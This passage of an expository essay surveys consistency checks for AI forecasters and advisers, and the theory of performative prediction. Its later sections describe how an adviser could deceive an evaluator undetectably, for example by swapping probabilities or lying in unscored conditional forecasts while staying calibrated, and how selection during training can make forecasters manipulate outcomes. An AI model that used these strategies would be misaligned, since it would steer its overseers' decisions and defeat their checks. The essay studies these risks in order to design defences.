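Anyone who bet according to inconsistent probabilities would lose money. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives a short example. Exactly one of two events, A and B, will happen, and an adviser gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5. If the adviser treats these as fair prices, it will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if A happens and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if B happens. Together the tickets cost 1.10 and pay exactly 1, so the adviser loses 0.10 whichever event happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

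Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is immune to a Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution fits them all. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using this theorem to test language models. The test calculates the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked, which a computer can do quickly. In the example, this profit is 0.05, and the bettor gets it by staking half a unit against each event.

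The Dutch book theorem applies to the probabilities that language models give, even though the models seldom bet. If a set of bets at those probabilities would guarantee a loss, no single probability distribution is consistent with all the model's answers, so they cannot all be correct.

In practice, evaluators usually test a few simple requirements. Write F(P) for the probability that the adviser gives to P.

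| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(P′), where P′ is P in other words |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), if P implies Q |
| Conjunction | F(P) + F(Q) − 1 ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ the smaller of F(P) and F(Q) |
| Conditional probability | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) |

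The expected-evidence check can connect a distant forecast to a near one. Suppose an adviser gives a twenty-year programme a 60 per cent chance of success if its first-year pilot works and a 20 per cent chance if the pilot fails. If the adviser also gives the pilot a 25 per cent chance of working, its overall forecast must be 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.30, so an overall forecast of 50 per cent would be inconsistent. The pilot's result will help to test the 25 per cent forecast, but not the 60 and 20 per cent forecasts for the programme.

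### Chess engines, sports records and bail

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed these checks to find mistakes in AI systems that outperform their human judges. Chess engines were the clearest example. People cannot reliably tell whether a top engine has evaluated a position correctly, but even a beginner knows that rotating a board without pawns or castling rights should not change the evaluation.

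The researchers gave 200,000 such positions to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human, and compared its evaluations before and after rotating or reflecting the board. The evaluations, which run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. In a position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning, but the estimate fell to zero after Black played the move the engine recommended. Large failures were rare, but a program that searched for them found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

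Fluri and colleagues then tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on forecasting questions. They counted a failure as "strong" if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5-turbo had strong failures on 52.6 per cent of negation pairs and GPT-4 on 10.9 per cent. On a harder check, which compares F(A given B) × F(B) with F(B given A) × F(A), the rates were 68.6 and 58.8 per cent. Some forecasts also showed sporting records getting worse in later years, which is impossible.

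In the legal experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, first with their original criminal records and then with altered ones. In 78 cases, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Unlike the forecasting checks, this check requires a small value judgment, that a worse record should never help a suspect get bail. Almost everyone would accept that, and the evaluator still doesn't have to decide who deserves bail.

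A failed check shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. It also doesn't show that the evaluator should ignore the adviser. For example, the chess engine Leela gave inconsistent evaluations of some positions but still played better chess than the people who found the inconsistencies.

### Measuring inconsistency

A system that may answer 48 per cent on one run and 50 on the next can't be expected to be perfectly consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures the size of each inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it.

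If a bookmaker never changed a set of inconsistent prices, a trader could repeat the same bets and make unlimited money. The arbitrage metric therefore uses a market whose prices move as the trader buys and sells. A trader who moves the price of an event from f to p earns the improvement in log score, which is log(p/f) if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it does not. The metric is the largest total profit the trader can guarantee.

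Suppose an adviser gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, which implies 0.4 for the event. The trader's best plan is to move both prices to the values that match a probability of about 0.4495 for the event. The profit is

log(0.4495/0.5) + log(0.4495/0.4) ≈ 0.01 if the event happens, and

log(0.5505/0.5) + log(0.5505/0.6) ≈ 0.01 if it does not.

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the metric reaches 0.01. Forecasts of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its negation add up to 0.9 instead of 1 and give a metric of about 0.057, so they fail. The metric uses logarithms, so an error of the same size raises it more when forecasts are near 0 or 1.

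The researchers tested models available in 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, several versions of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1-mini. They took 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 from news articles, combined them into sets of related questions, and asked the models each question separately. Because all the original questions had known answers, the researchers could compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last two columns give the share of checks that o1-mini failed.

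| Check | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failures, platform | o1-mini failures, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% | 18% |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% | 23% |
| Limits on "P or Q" | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% | 48% |
| F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% | 57% |
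| F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% | 63% |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| Two conditions in a row | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% | 54% |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | 45% |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | – | – |

Inconsistency on the conditional-probability checks predicted inaccurate forecasts well, but inconsistency on the expected-evidence check barely predicted them. On news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation check tended to be slightly less accurate. These figures come from a small group of forecasters, and with so many correlations, some will be high by chance.

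Better models also tend to do better across tasks. Paleka and colleagues compared their results with MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and found that MMLU error rates correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency measured by the arbitrage metric predicted forecasting accuracy only slightly better than MMLU did. A second metric, which measures how far the answers stray from what random sampling alone would produce, had stronger correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

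The researchers also released 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Evaluators can use these checks now to measure consistency, and once the questions resolve, they can see whether the most consistent forecasters were also the most accurate.

### Results for newer models

By late 2026, the strongest models had become much more consistent, at least on questions that came with all the evidence they needed. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on a harder version of the expected-evidence check, in which the model has to infer a hidden fact from records. In one question, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often some of them have been right before. There is a 25.8 per cent chance that one of the papers, the Gazette, is a careful source. The plant has an 11.4 per cent chance of closing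 if the paper is careful and a 37.4 per cent chance if it is careless. Together these give

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. All seven models usually passed simpler checks, such as whether their probabilities for the possible hidden facts added up to 1. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps that remained when Potash reworded the questions. GLM 5.3 had the same average gap as Gemini, but its gaps mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging several answers would remove much of the inconsistency.

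Because every question had an exact answer, Potash could also check whether inconsistency was a useful warning. In every model, direct answers with large gaps had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with small gaps. Some of this is unavoidable, since two estimates far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Inconsistency did not show which estimate to use. When Gemini's two estimates clearly disagreed, the implied one was closer to the truth in 64 per cent of cases, but for Haiku it was closer in only 28 per cent.

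One failure is especially relevant to advice about actions. DeepSeek V4-Pro estimated that a battery had a 67.35 per cent chance of keeping its capacity if technicians charged it slowly. That was the success rate among batteries that had in fact been charged slowly. But technicians had mostly used slow charging on the production line where it worked better, so the correct figure for a battery picked at random was 60.5 per cent. The model's answers to the separate parts of the question implied 60.5 per cent, so comparing that figure with its direct estimate exposed the mistake without further battery tests.

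Asking related questions in one chat rather than in separate chats also affects the result. Filbry and colleagues tested three somewhat older models on 30 sets of open forecasting questions. When they asked related questions in separate chats, nearly every model failed each kind of check more than half the time. When they asked the same questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed three of the 30 sets and Gemma 4 failed one. In a single chat, a model can use its earlier answers to make later ones match. This helps a user who wants a coherent set of probabilities, but it also makes the test easier to pass. An evaluator looking for mistakes should therefore use separate chats.

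### How to pass without knowing anything

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. Applying their formulas shows that it passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the two on conditional probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and the one that requires F(P or Q) to equal F(P) + F(Q but not P). The three checks it fails had the strongest correlations with accuracy on the news questions, perhaps partly because a forecaster cannot pass them just by staying near 50 per cent.

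An adviser can pass all ten checks with a little more effort and no knowledge of the future. It treats unrelated events as separate coin tosses, so for any two of them it gives a probability of 0.5 to each, 0.25 to both happening and 0.75 to at least one happening. It must also recognise when one question is the negation, paraphrase or consequence of another, which takes logic and an understanding of language.

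Making a model more consistent does not reliably make it more accurate. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Its strong failures on negation fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but those on paraphrases rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. Paleka and colleagues intervened more directly, replacing GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the consistent ones that their imaginary trader would choose. For example, if two wordings of a question got 0.5 and 0.6, the new forecast was about 0.55. The model became more consistent on the checks used to adjust its forecasts, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in its Brier score. This makes sense because averaging two answers removes their disagreement without adding any information about the event.

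Training models to forecast accurately looks more promising. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for forecasting real outcomes well and found that its arbitrage violations also fell, although they had not trained it for consistency. Learning about the world may therefore improve consistency more readily than consistency training improves knowledge. If developers train a model on consistency checks, good results on those checks become weaker evidence of accuracy, because the model may have learned only to pass them.

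The most serious limitation, which follows from de Finetti's theorem, is that any probability distribution passes every check, whether or not it resembles the world. An adviser could invent a detailed history of the next thirty years, assign probability 1 to everything that happens in it and 0 to everything else, and never contradict itself. It could even choose a history that agrees with every fact the evaluator can verify. Andrews notes that once a model's answers satisfy the full set of requirements, no further test of the same answers can show that they are irrational. Asking more questions helps only if the adviser has trouble keeping its answers consistent.

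To find an error that all the answers share, the evaluator needs information beyond the answers themselves. *Probability Contracts* (2026) uses questions with exact solutions to measure the shared error of a model's reports separately from the disagreement between them. A question about 2050 has no such solution, so the evaluator has to rely on the adviser's record on other questions.

### Consistent recommendations

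Recommendations can contradict one another too. Suppose an adviser recommends plan A over plan B, B over C, and C over A. A client who has plan A and follows this advice will pay a small fee to switch to C, another to switch to B, and a third to end up back with A. Economists call this a money pump. The evaluator can object to the advice without having any opinion about the three plans.

Choices about how to spend money allow a more thorough test. Suppose an adviser has 9 pounds to spend on rice and beans. When rice costs 2 pounds a bag and beans cost 1, it buys four bags of rice and one of beans. When the prices are swapped, it buys one bag of rice and four of beans. Each time, it could have bought the other combination for only 6 pounds, so no consistent preferences that favour more food over less could explain both choices. Andrews explains that Afriat's theorem gives a condition for detecting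 every contradiction of this kind. If a set of choices meets it, some utility function explains them all.

An adviser that gives both forecasts and recommendations must also make them consistent with each other. If it says that plan A is more likely to succeed than plan B, costs the same and has no other drawbacks, but still recommends B, the evaluator has good reason to ask why. Andrews reports that in 2026 Yamin and colleagues found mismatches of this general kind, in which language models made choices that their stated probabilities did not fully explain. However, people can disagree about what consistency requires. Standard expected utility theory rules out preferring known risks to unknown ones, but some people would want a cautious adviser to have that preference.

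Mazeika and colleagues (2025) argued that larger language models develop coherent preferences. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this by improving or worsening, in small steps, outcomes that models had compared before. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison only if it never became less likely to choose an outcome as that outcome improved.

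The full-size GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 per cent of these comparisons without reasoning and 58.6 per cent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1 and 74.3 per cent, so larger models in this family were not always more coherent. The test is strict because one small dip across seven versions counts as a failure. It also depends on agreement about which changes are improvements. The researchers dropped outcomes with no clear better or worse direction and had another model check the order of the rest. This makes the test fairer but builds some widely shared preferences into it.

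### The same advice under opposite framings

A useful adviser should not change its opinion to suit the wording of a question. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests this with about 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers overall, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary and even beneficial part of development. Another language model judges whether the two answers express the same view. The score runs from 0 for complete disagreement to 100 for complete agreement.

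Among the models of 2025, Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 68.8, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.3, GPT-5 scored 26.4 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19.5. The judge gave an average of only 81.5 even to answers that the researchers had written to agree completely, so the Claude models were closer to the practical maximum than they appear.

A model may score low partly because it is following instructions. The prompts tell it to explain why it holds a view, and it may write a good case for whichever view the prompt assigns. That helps someone preparing for a debate, but someone who wants advice about sweatshops will get an answer that depends more on how they worded the question than on the subject.

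High scores are also open to manipulation, because refusing both prompts counts as full agreement. A model that refused every question would score 100 and give no advice at all. Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation between models to refusals, but their own figures suggest that refusals did not produce Claude's lead. Haiku refused both prompts in 15.1 per cent of pairs, earning 100 points each time, and exactly one prompt in 30.4 per cent, earning 50. Subtracting these points leaves an average of about

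(68.8 − 15.1 − 15.2) / 0.545 ≈ 71

for the pairs in which it refused neither, slightly above its overall score. Answers that there was too little information to judge may have helped more. Sonnet 4 gave such answers to both prompts in 15 per cent of pairs.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well while favouring values that many people find undesirable. For example, an adviser that defended sweatshops in response to both prompts would get full marks. Andrews similarly points out that a model can satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

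Suppose plans A and B cost the same and have success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and the adviser wants the evaluator's project to fail. If the adviser reports these probabilities honestly and recommends B however the evaluator phrases the question, its advice is consistent. The evaluator can detect the problem only by applying its own preference for success over failure. The adviser can evade even this check by swapping the two probabilities. Its forecasts are still consistent, its recommendation now follows from them, and it appears to want what the evaluator wants. The evaluator will discover the deception only by following such advice many times and finding that plans forecast to succeed 50 per cent of the time succeed a quarter of the time.

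## Forecasts that change what they predict

A newspaper that forecasts a run on a bank can help cause one, because depositors who read the forecast may withdraw their money. Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the subject, covers forecasts that come true or fail because people heard them.

The argument that proper scoring rules reward honesty assumed that the report does not affect the probability of the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. If the adviser reports the probability y, then f(y) is the probability of the event once people have heard the report. A fixed point is a report for which f(y) = y, so it is still accurate after people have responded to it. Oesterheld and colleagues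 treat fixed points as the standard of honesty because an evaluator can rely on them when making decisions.

A fixed point always exists if small changes in the forecast lead only to small changes in f(y), but otherwise there may be none. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 infections exceeds 50 per cent. A forecast above 50 per cent leads to distancing, which always prevents the infections in this example. Any other forecast leads to no distancing, and the infections always occur, so no forecast is accurate.

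With influence, the expected Brier score becomes

f(y)(1 − f(y)) + (y − f(y))².

Without influence over the event, the adviser could change only the second term. Now it can also reduce the first by pushing the event's probability towards 0 or 1.

### The bank run

In the main example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers respond according to

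f(y) = y − 1.5 × (y − 0.1)(y − 0.6)(y − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The table compares them with two other reports, using the Brier score and the quadratic score. The quadratic score is 1 minus twice the Brier score, so a higher quadratic score is better.

| Announced chance of a run | Chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
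| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 | 0.892 |

If the adviser considers only accurate forecasts, the score gives it no reason to prefer a calm week to a probable collapse, because forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent get the same score. If it considers every forecast, it scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which is slightly wrong but makes the outcome easier to predict.

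The scoring rule is neutral about bank runs. Announcing one scores higher because of how these readers react, and if they reacted in exactly the opposite way, the best report would be that a run is impossible. But almost any evaluator would object to raising the chance of a run from 10 to 94.6 per cent for an extra 0.072 points, and a value-neutral score doesn't include that objection. Leaving it out does no harm while the adviser only observes, but it becomes a serious defect once the adviser can affect the result.

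### Why the best-scoring report is usually inaccurate

The same thing happens under other scoring rules and with milder readers. Let G be the convex function behind a proper scoring rule, as before. A report of y earns G(y) + G′(y)(f(y) − y) on average, and the slope of this expression is

G″(y)(f(y) − y) + G′(y)f′(y).

At a fixed point the first part is zero, which leaves G′(y)f′(y). The adviser can improve its score by moving away from the fixed point unless this is also zero. That happens only where a small change in the forecast has no effect on the event, or at the lowest point of G, which for the Brier score is 50 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly where it gives some outcome a probability of 0.

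They also limit how inaccurate the best-scoring report can be. If L is the steepest slope of f, then for two outcomes

|y − f(y)| ≤ L × |G′(y)| / G″(y).

The error is at most the strength of the adviser's influence, L, times how much the scoring rule rewards a more predictable event, divided by how sharply it penalizes small misreports. For the Brier score, this limit is L × |y − 0.5|, which is at most L/2.

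Suppose 60 per cent is the only forecast that would be accurate once announced, and the true probability moves 3 points in the same direction for every 10 points the adviser's report departs from it. The best-scoring report is then 67.5 per cent, which makes the true probability 62.25 per cent. Stronger influence can make an extreme report score best. If the accurate forecast is 51 per cent and the true probability moves 5 points for every 10, the adviser scores best by announcing 100 per cent, and the event then has a probability of 75.5 per cent.

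To see how large the errors are with more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random relationships between forecasts of five outcomes and their true probabilities. They found the best-scoring report for each of the 948 that their computer could solve in time. The average distance between the report and the truth was 0.10, about the same as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The relationships were all linear and none came from a real audience, so the results show only that sizeable errors don't require a contrived example.

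### Scoring rules designed for influence

For two outcomes, an evaluator can make the error as small as it likes by choosing a rule for which G′/G″ is small everywhere. With G(y) = e^(Ky)/K, the ratio is 1/K. If L is 0.5 and the evaluator will tolerate an error of 1 percentage point, it needs K = 50.

This rule's penalties vary enormously. With K = 50, the rule penalizes a small misreport near 67 per cent over 4,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 50 per cent. A model trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well near 67 per cent and badly near 50. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a small guaranteed error has this defect, which worsens exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

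The rule still favours some fixed points over others. At a fixed point the adviser scores G(y), and since this G rises with y, the adviser at the newspaper would choose the forecast near 90 per cent. If the rule were reversed so that scores were highest near 0, it would choose the one near 10 per cent. An evaluator who chooses between the two versions is therefore deciding whether the bank is likely to survive.

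With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A false forecast of a single event can only be too high or too low, but with three outcomes the adviser can also shift probability among them in a direction that leaves G unchanged. Oesterheld and colleagues construct an audience whose reaction to such a shift changes the true probabilities in the adviser's favor. When the forecast has only a weak influence on the outcome, the unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to that influence.

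Boeken and colleagues propose scoring the inaccuracy alone. If the same forecast y applies to n similar cases and the event happens in a share r of them, they estimate (y − f(y))² by

(r − y)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in r. On average, the estimate is lowest at a fixed point, if there is one, so the adviser gains nothing by making events more predictable. But the method needs at least two outcomes for each forecast, and a forecast about a particular bank produces only one. The method also treats all fixed points alike, so whatever else influences the adviser determines the choice between 10 and 90 per cent.

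### How a trained model could come to use its influence

Whether a forecasting model learns to give the best-scoring report depends partly on how training adjusts it. Suppose a model announces 90 per cent for many banks like the one above. One kind of training takes the outcomes as given and moves each forecast towards the number that would have scored better on them. Since runs happen 90 per cent of the time, the forecast stays where it is on average. Another kind tries out several forecasts, lets each affect the outcome, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This moves the model towards announcing 100 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues put policy gradients, a common reinforcement learning method, in the second kind.

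Developers already train forecasting models by reinforcement learning. Turtel and colleagues did so in their comparison of five scoring rules, and *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a forecasting agent rewarded mainly by its Brier score. In both cases the questions had already resolved, so the model could not affect the answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes FutureWorld, a system in which a model forecasts open questions and is rewarded after they resolve. Such training could reward the model for influencing outcomes if people acted on its forecasts before the questions resolved, but not if nobody outside the project saw them.

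*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a model might come to exploit its influence even if its developers never deliberately train it on the effects of its forecasts. The evidence for these four ways is uneven. Hudson's remedy is to have advisers compete in a zero-sum contest over forecasts conditional on the evaluator's action.

A model might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score, because developers built it to or because it learned to. If such a model understood how its forecasts influence outcomes, it would by definition find the best-scoring one. Hudson cites a theoretical paper, but no experiment, for the possibility that models learn to search this way.

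Selection among models has the best experimental support. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested a small model that predicted two quantities, each with an average of zero. The correct prediction was zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict later. Models trained in the ordinary way almost never did this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the models often made the wrong prediction that improved their later scores.

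In a second test, each model played a game against its own previous move and was meant to maximize only its immediate reward. Population-based training again produced models that chose moves that lowered that reward to raise the next one. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also produced such models in three of five runs, without any selection among models.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions changed what users liked and whether they came back. With population-based training, the recommender became more accurate but also changed its users faster. The researchers built the influence into all these toy worlds, so the experiments don't show how often the problem arises in practice. But they do show that adding a selection step can make a harmless training method manipulative without changing how it is scored. A company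 that replaced its public forecasters every year with whichever had scored best would be adding such a step. Hudson mentions economic competition as another possible source of selection.

A model trained only on past events might also start to use its influence after release, when it detects that people will act on its answers. Hudson cites work on models that pursue unintended goals in new situations, but that work does not show forecasters doing this. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a more benign possibility, in which a model trained on historical data simply adjusts its forecast to match its representation of the world. If that representation includes the forecast's effect, the model can settle only on a fixed point. No experiment has yet shown which account is correct.

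The remaining route is that developers may one day build powerful models without gradient-based training. Hudson offers no evidence that they will, but if they do, the reassuring results about ordinary training may not apply.

### Training that settles on a fixed point

One reply is to use only training that treats outcomes as given. In the simplest version, developers repeatedly replace the forecast y with f(y), the frequency that followed it. For the bank, a first forecast of 50 per cent falls to 47.6, then 44.6, and eventually 10, while a first forecast of 70 per cent rises to 71.8, then 73.8, and eventually 90.

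The final forecast is accurate either way, but the starting point determines whether the bank will probably fail. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than letting a model pick its fixed point to serve a goal. That is a reasonable defence against manipulation, but it doesn't protect depositors from a starting point that makes failure likely.

This approach assumes that people do not react too strongly to small changes in the forecast, since otherwise the process may never settle. It also assumes that no other part of development rewards influence. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that developers who search for the training settings with the highest total score can bring back the incentive the training method removed. Krueger and colleagues tried to block such effects by rotating models among separate copies of their environment, so that one model's manipulation would benefit another.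 This worked well in the two simple tests but failed in the news recommender.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle", which is rewarded only for answers that cannot influence the outcome they predict. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides what happens next.

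1. Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer.
2. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

The oracle gets no reward when anyone reads its answer, so it cannot increase its reward by influencing readers. Its best strategy is to forecast what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

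Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6 without publicity, the network learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero only on forecasts that nobody read. An accurate public forecast would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

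Whether a forecast should account for its own effect depends on why the user wants it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want warnings that prove false because someone acts on them. These people need a forecast of what would happen if nobody heard the warning. An investor who wants to know next year's profit needs a forecast that includes the effect of publishing it.

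The design also assumes that the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic scoring and that the outcome can be measured without anyone seeing the answer. An evaluator who asks whether a medical treatment will work, for example, must be ready to test it even if the answer stays hidden. The evaluator also must not ask a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is hidden, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so users still receive every real answer.

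### Fining the adviser for misreports

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) considers an adviser who is fined if an audit exposes a misreport. The event has probability p before the forecast, and the chance of exposure grows with the square of the gap between p and the report. For two simple ways the forecast can influence the event, Chan proves that under any strictly proper scoring rule, no fine is large enough to make p the best report unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1. This is because a very small misreport improves the score with almost no risk of exposure.

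Take the earlier case with an accurate forecast of 60 per cent and a best-scoring report of 67.5, and let the chance of exposure equal the squared gap. With a fine of c, the best report under the Brier score becomes

0.6 + 0.06/(0.8 + 2c).

On a scale where the worst possible Brier score is 1, a penalty of 2.6 lowers the reported probability to 61 per cent, and a penalty of 29.6 lowers it to 60.1 per cent.

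Chan's solution is to pay the adviser a fixed fee and rely entirely on the audit. Since the adviser can then gain nothing from its influence, it does best to report p and avoid the fine. But the auditor must know something about p to detect misreports, in which case the evaluator may hardly need the adviser. Chan acknowledges this and adds that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. A developer could subtract a penalty during training, but would need to know p to calculate it.

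The audit may also reward the wrong forecast. In one of Chan's models, a confident election forecast makes the favourite's supporters less likely to vote. If a candidate has an 80 per cent chance of winning before any forecast, publishing that figure reduces the chance to 69.2 per cent. A forecast of about 73 per cent would be accurate once published, but it would count as a misreport under the audit.

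### Choosing between accurate forecasts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even a purely predictive AI may in effect be free to choose which self-fulfilling forecast to give. In response, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) to train a predictor on a fixed body of data and never let the consequences of its published answers affect its training or the choice of its successors. Separate code would decide whether to release each answer.

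There is a proof that this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor under certain assumptions, mainly that such predictors are very rare among the possible ones and that training does not steer towards them. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or misuse. The design is also incomplete, because the stage that labels source material as either fact or somebody's claim exists only as a list of requirements.

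The rule against choosing successors by their results conflicts with the usual advice to prefer forecasters with good records. The conflict does not matter for questions the forecasts could not have affected, such as the number of protests in Niger next month. But for a widely read forecaster of bank runs, an excellent record might reflect influence as much as knowledge, and an evaluator who rewards it may select for the wrong skill.

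The code that Bengio and colleagues put around the predictor may take account of consequences, but only through explicit criteria that people can audit. It withholds an answer if the predicted chance of a specified harm is too much higher with the answer than without it. In the bank example, this check could block the 90 per cent forecast and allow the 10 per cent one. Someone would first have to list a bank run as a harm and set the threshold, but would not have to write down a full utility function.

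## Choosing between actions on the strength of conditional forecasts

A public forecast of a bank run is dangerous because it changes what depositors do. An evaluator can often avoid this problem by asking for a separate forecast for each action that might follow. Boeken and colleagues apply this to their example of a government's response to Covid-19, in which no single forecast of infections could be accurate. A forecaster can instead predict many infections without social distancing and few with it. Both forecasts stay accurate whatever the government does after reading them, as long as they affect infections only through the choice of policy.

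Conditional forecasts also seem to suit an evaluator who wants to keep their preferences private, but they let an adviser steer the choice. The evaluator asks what each plan would lead to, picks the best one, and later scores the forecast for that plan against the result. The adviser can use the forecasts for the other plans to steer the choice because those forecasts are never scored.

Suppose plan A would succeed with probability 0.5 and plan B with probability 0.25. The adviser knows this, and the evaluator wants success and uses the log score. If the adviser is honest, the evaluator picks A and the adviser expects

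0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.5 × log 0.5 ≈ −0.693.

If the adviser reports 0.2 for A and tells the truth about B, the evaluator picks B and the adviser expects

0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75 ≈ −0.562.

The lie improves the adviser's score and halves the evaluator's chance of success. The evaluator cannot detect it from the record, because plans like B succeed a quarter of the time, as the adviser forecast. An adviser could lie this way for years and remain perfectly calibrated on the forecasts that anyone checked.

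Keeping preferences private helps only if the adviser is unsure what they are. If the evaluator secretly wanted failure, understating A's chance of success would lead the evaluator to pick A, and the adviser would get a poor score for its false forecast. In this example, honesty is the better strategy if the adviser puts the chance that the evaluator wants success below about 62 per cent. Few evaluators could keep the adviser's estimate that low, because the adviser would expect them to want their own project to succeed.

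Forecasters can still gain by misleading the evaluator when forecasts are collected from many people. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed decision markets in 1999, suggested cancelling bets on actions that the evaluator does not take. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, imagine a manager using such markets to hire one of two developers, here called Ann and Bob. The prices give Ann a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and Bob an 80 per cent chance. A trader thinks Ann's chance is really 70 per cent and agrees with Bob's price. Traders earn money by improving on the previous forecast, so this trader can profit only if the manager hires Ann. The trader can bring that about by raising Ann's price to 70 and pushing Bob's below it, despite believing that Bob is the better choice.

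### The theorem of Othman and Sandholm

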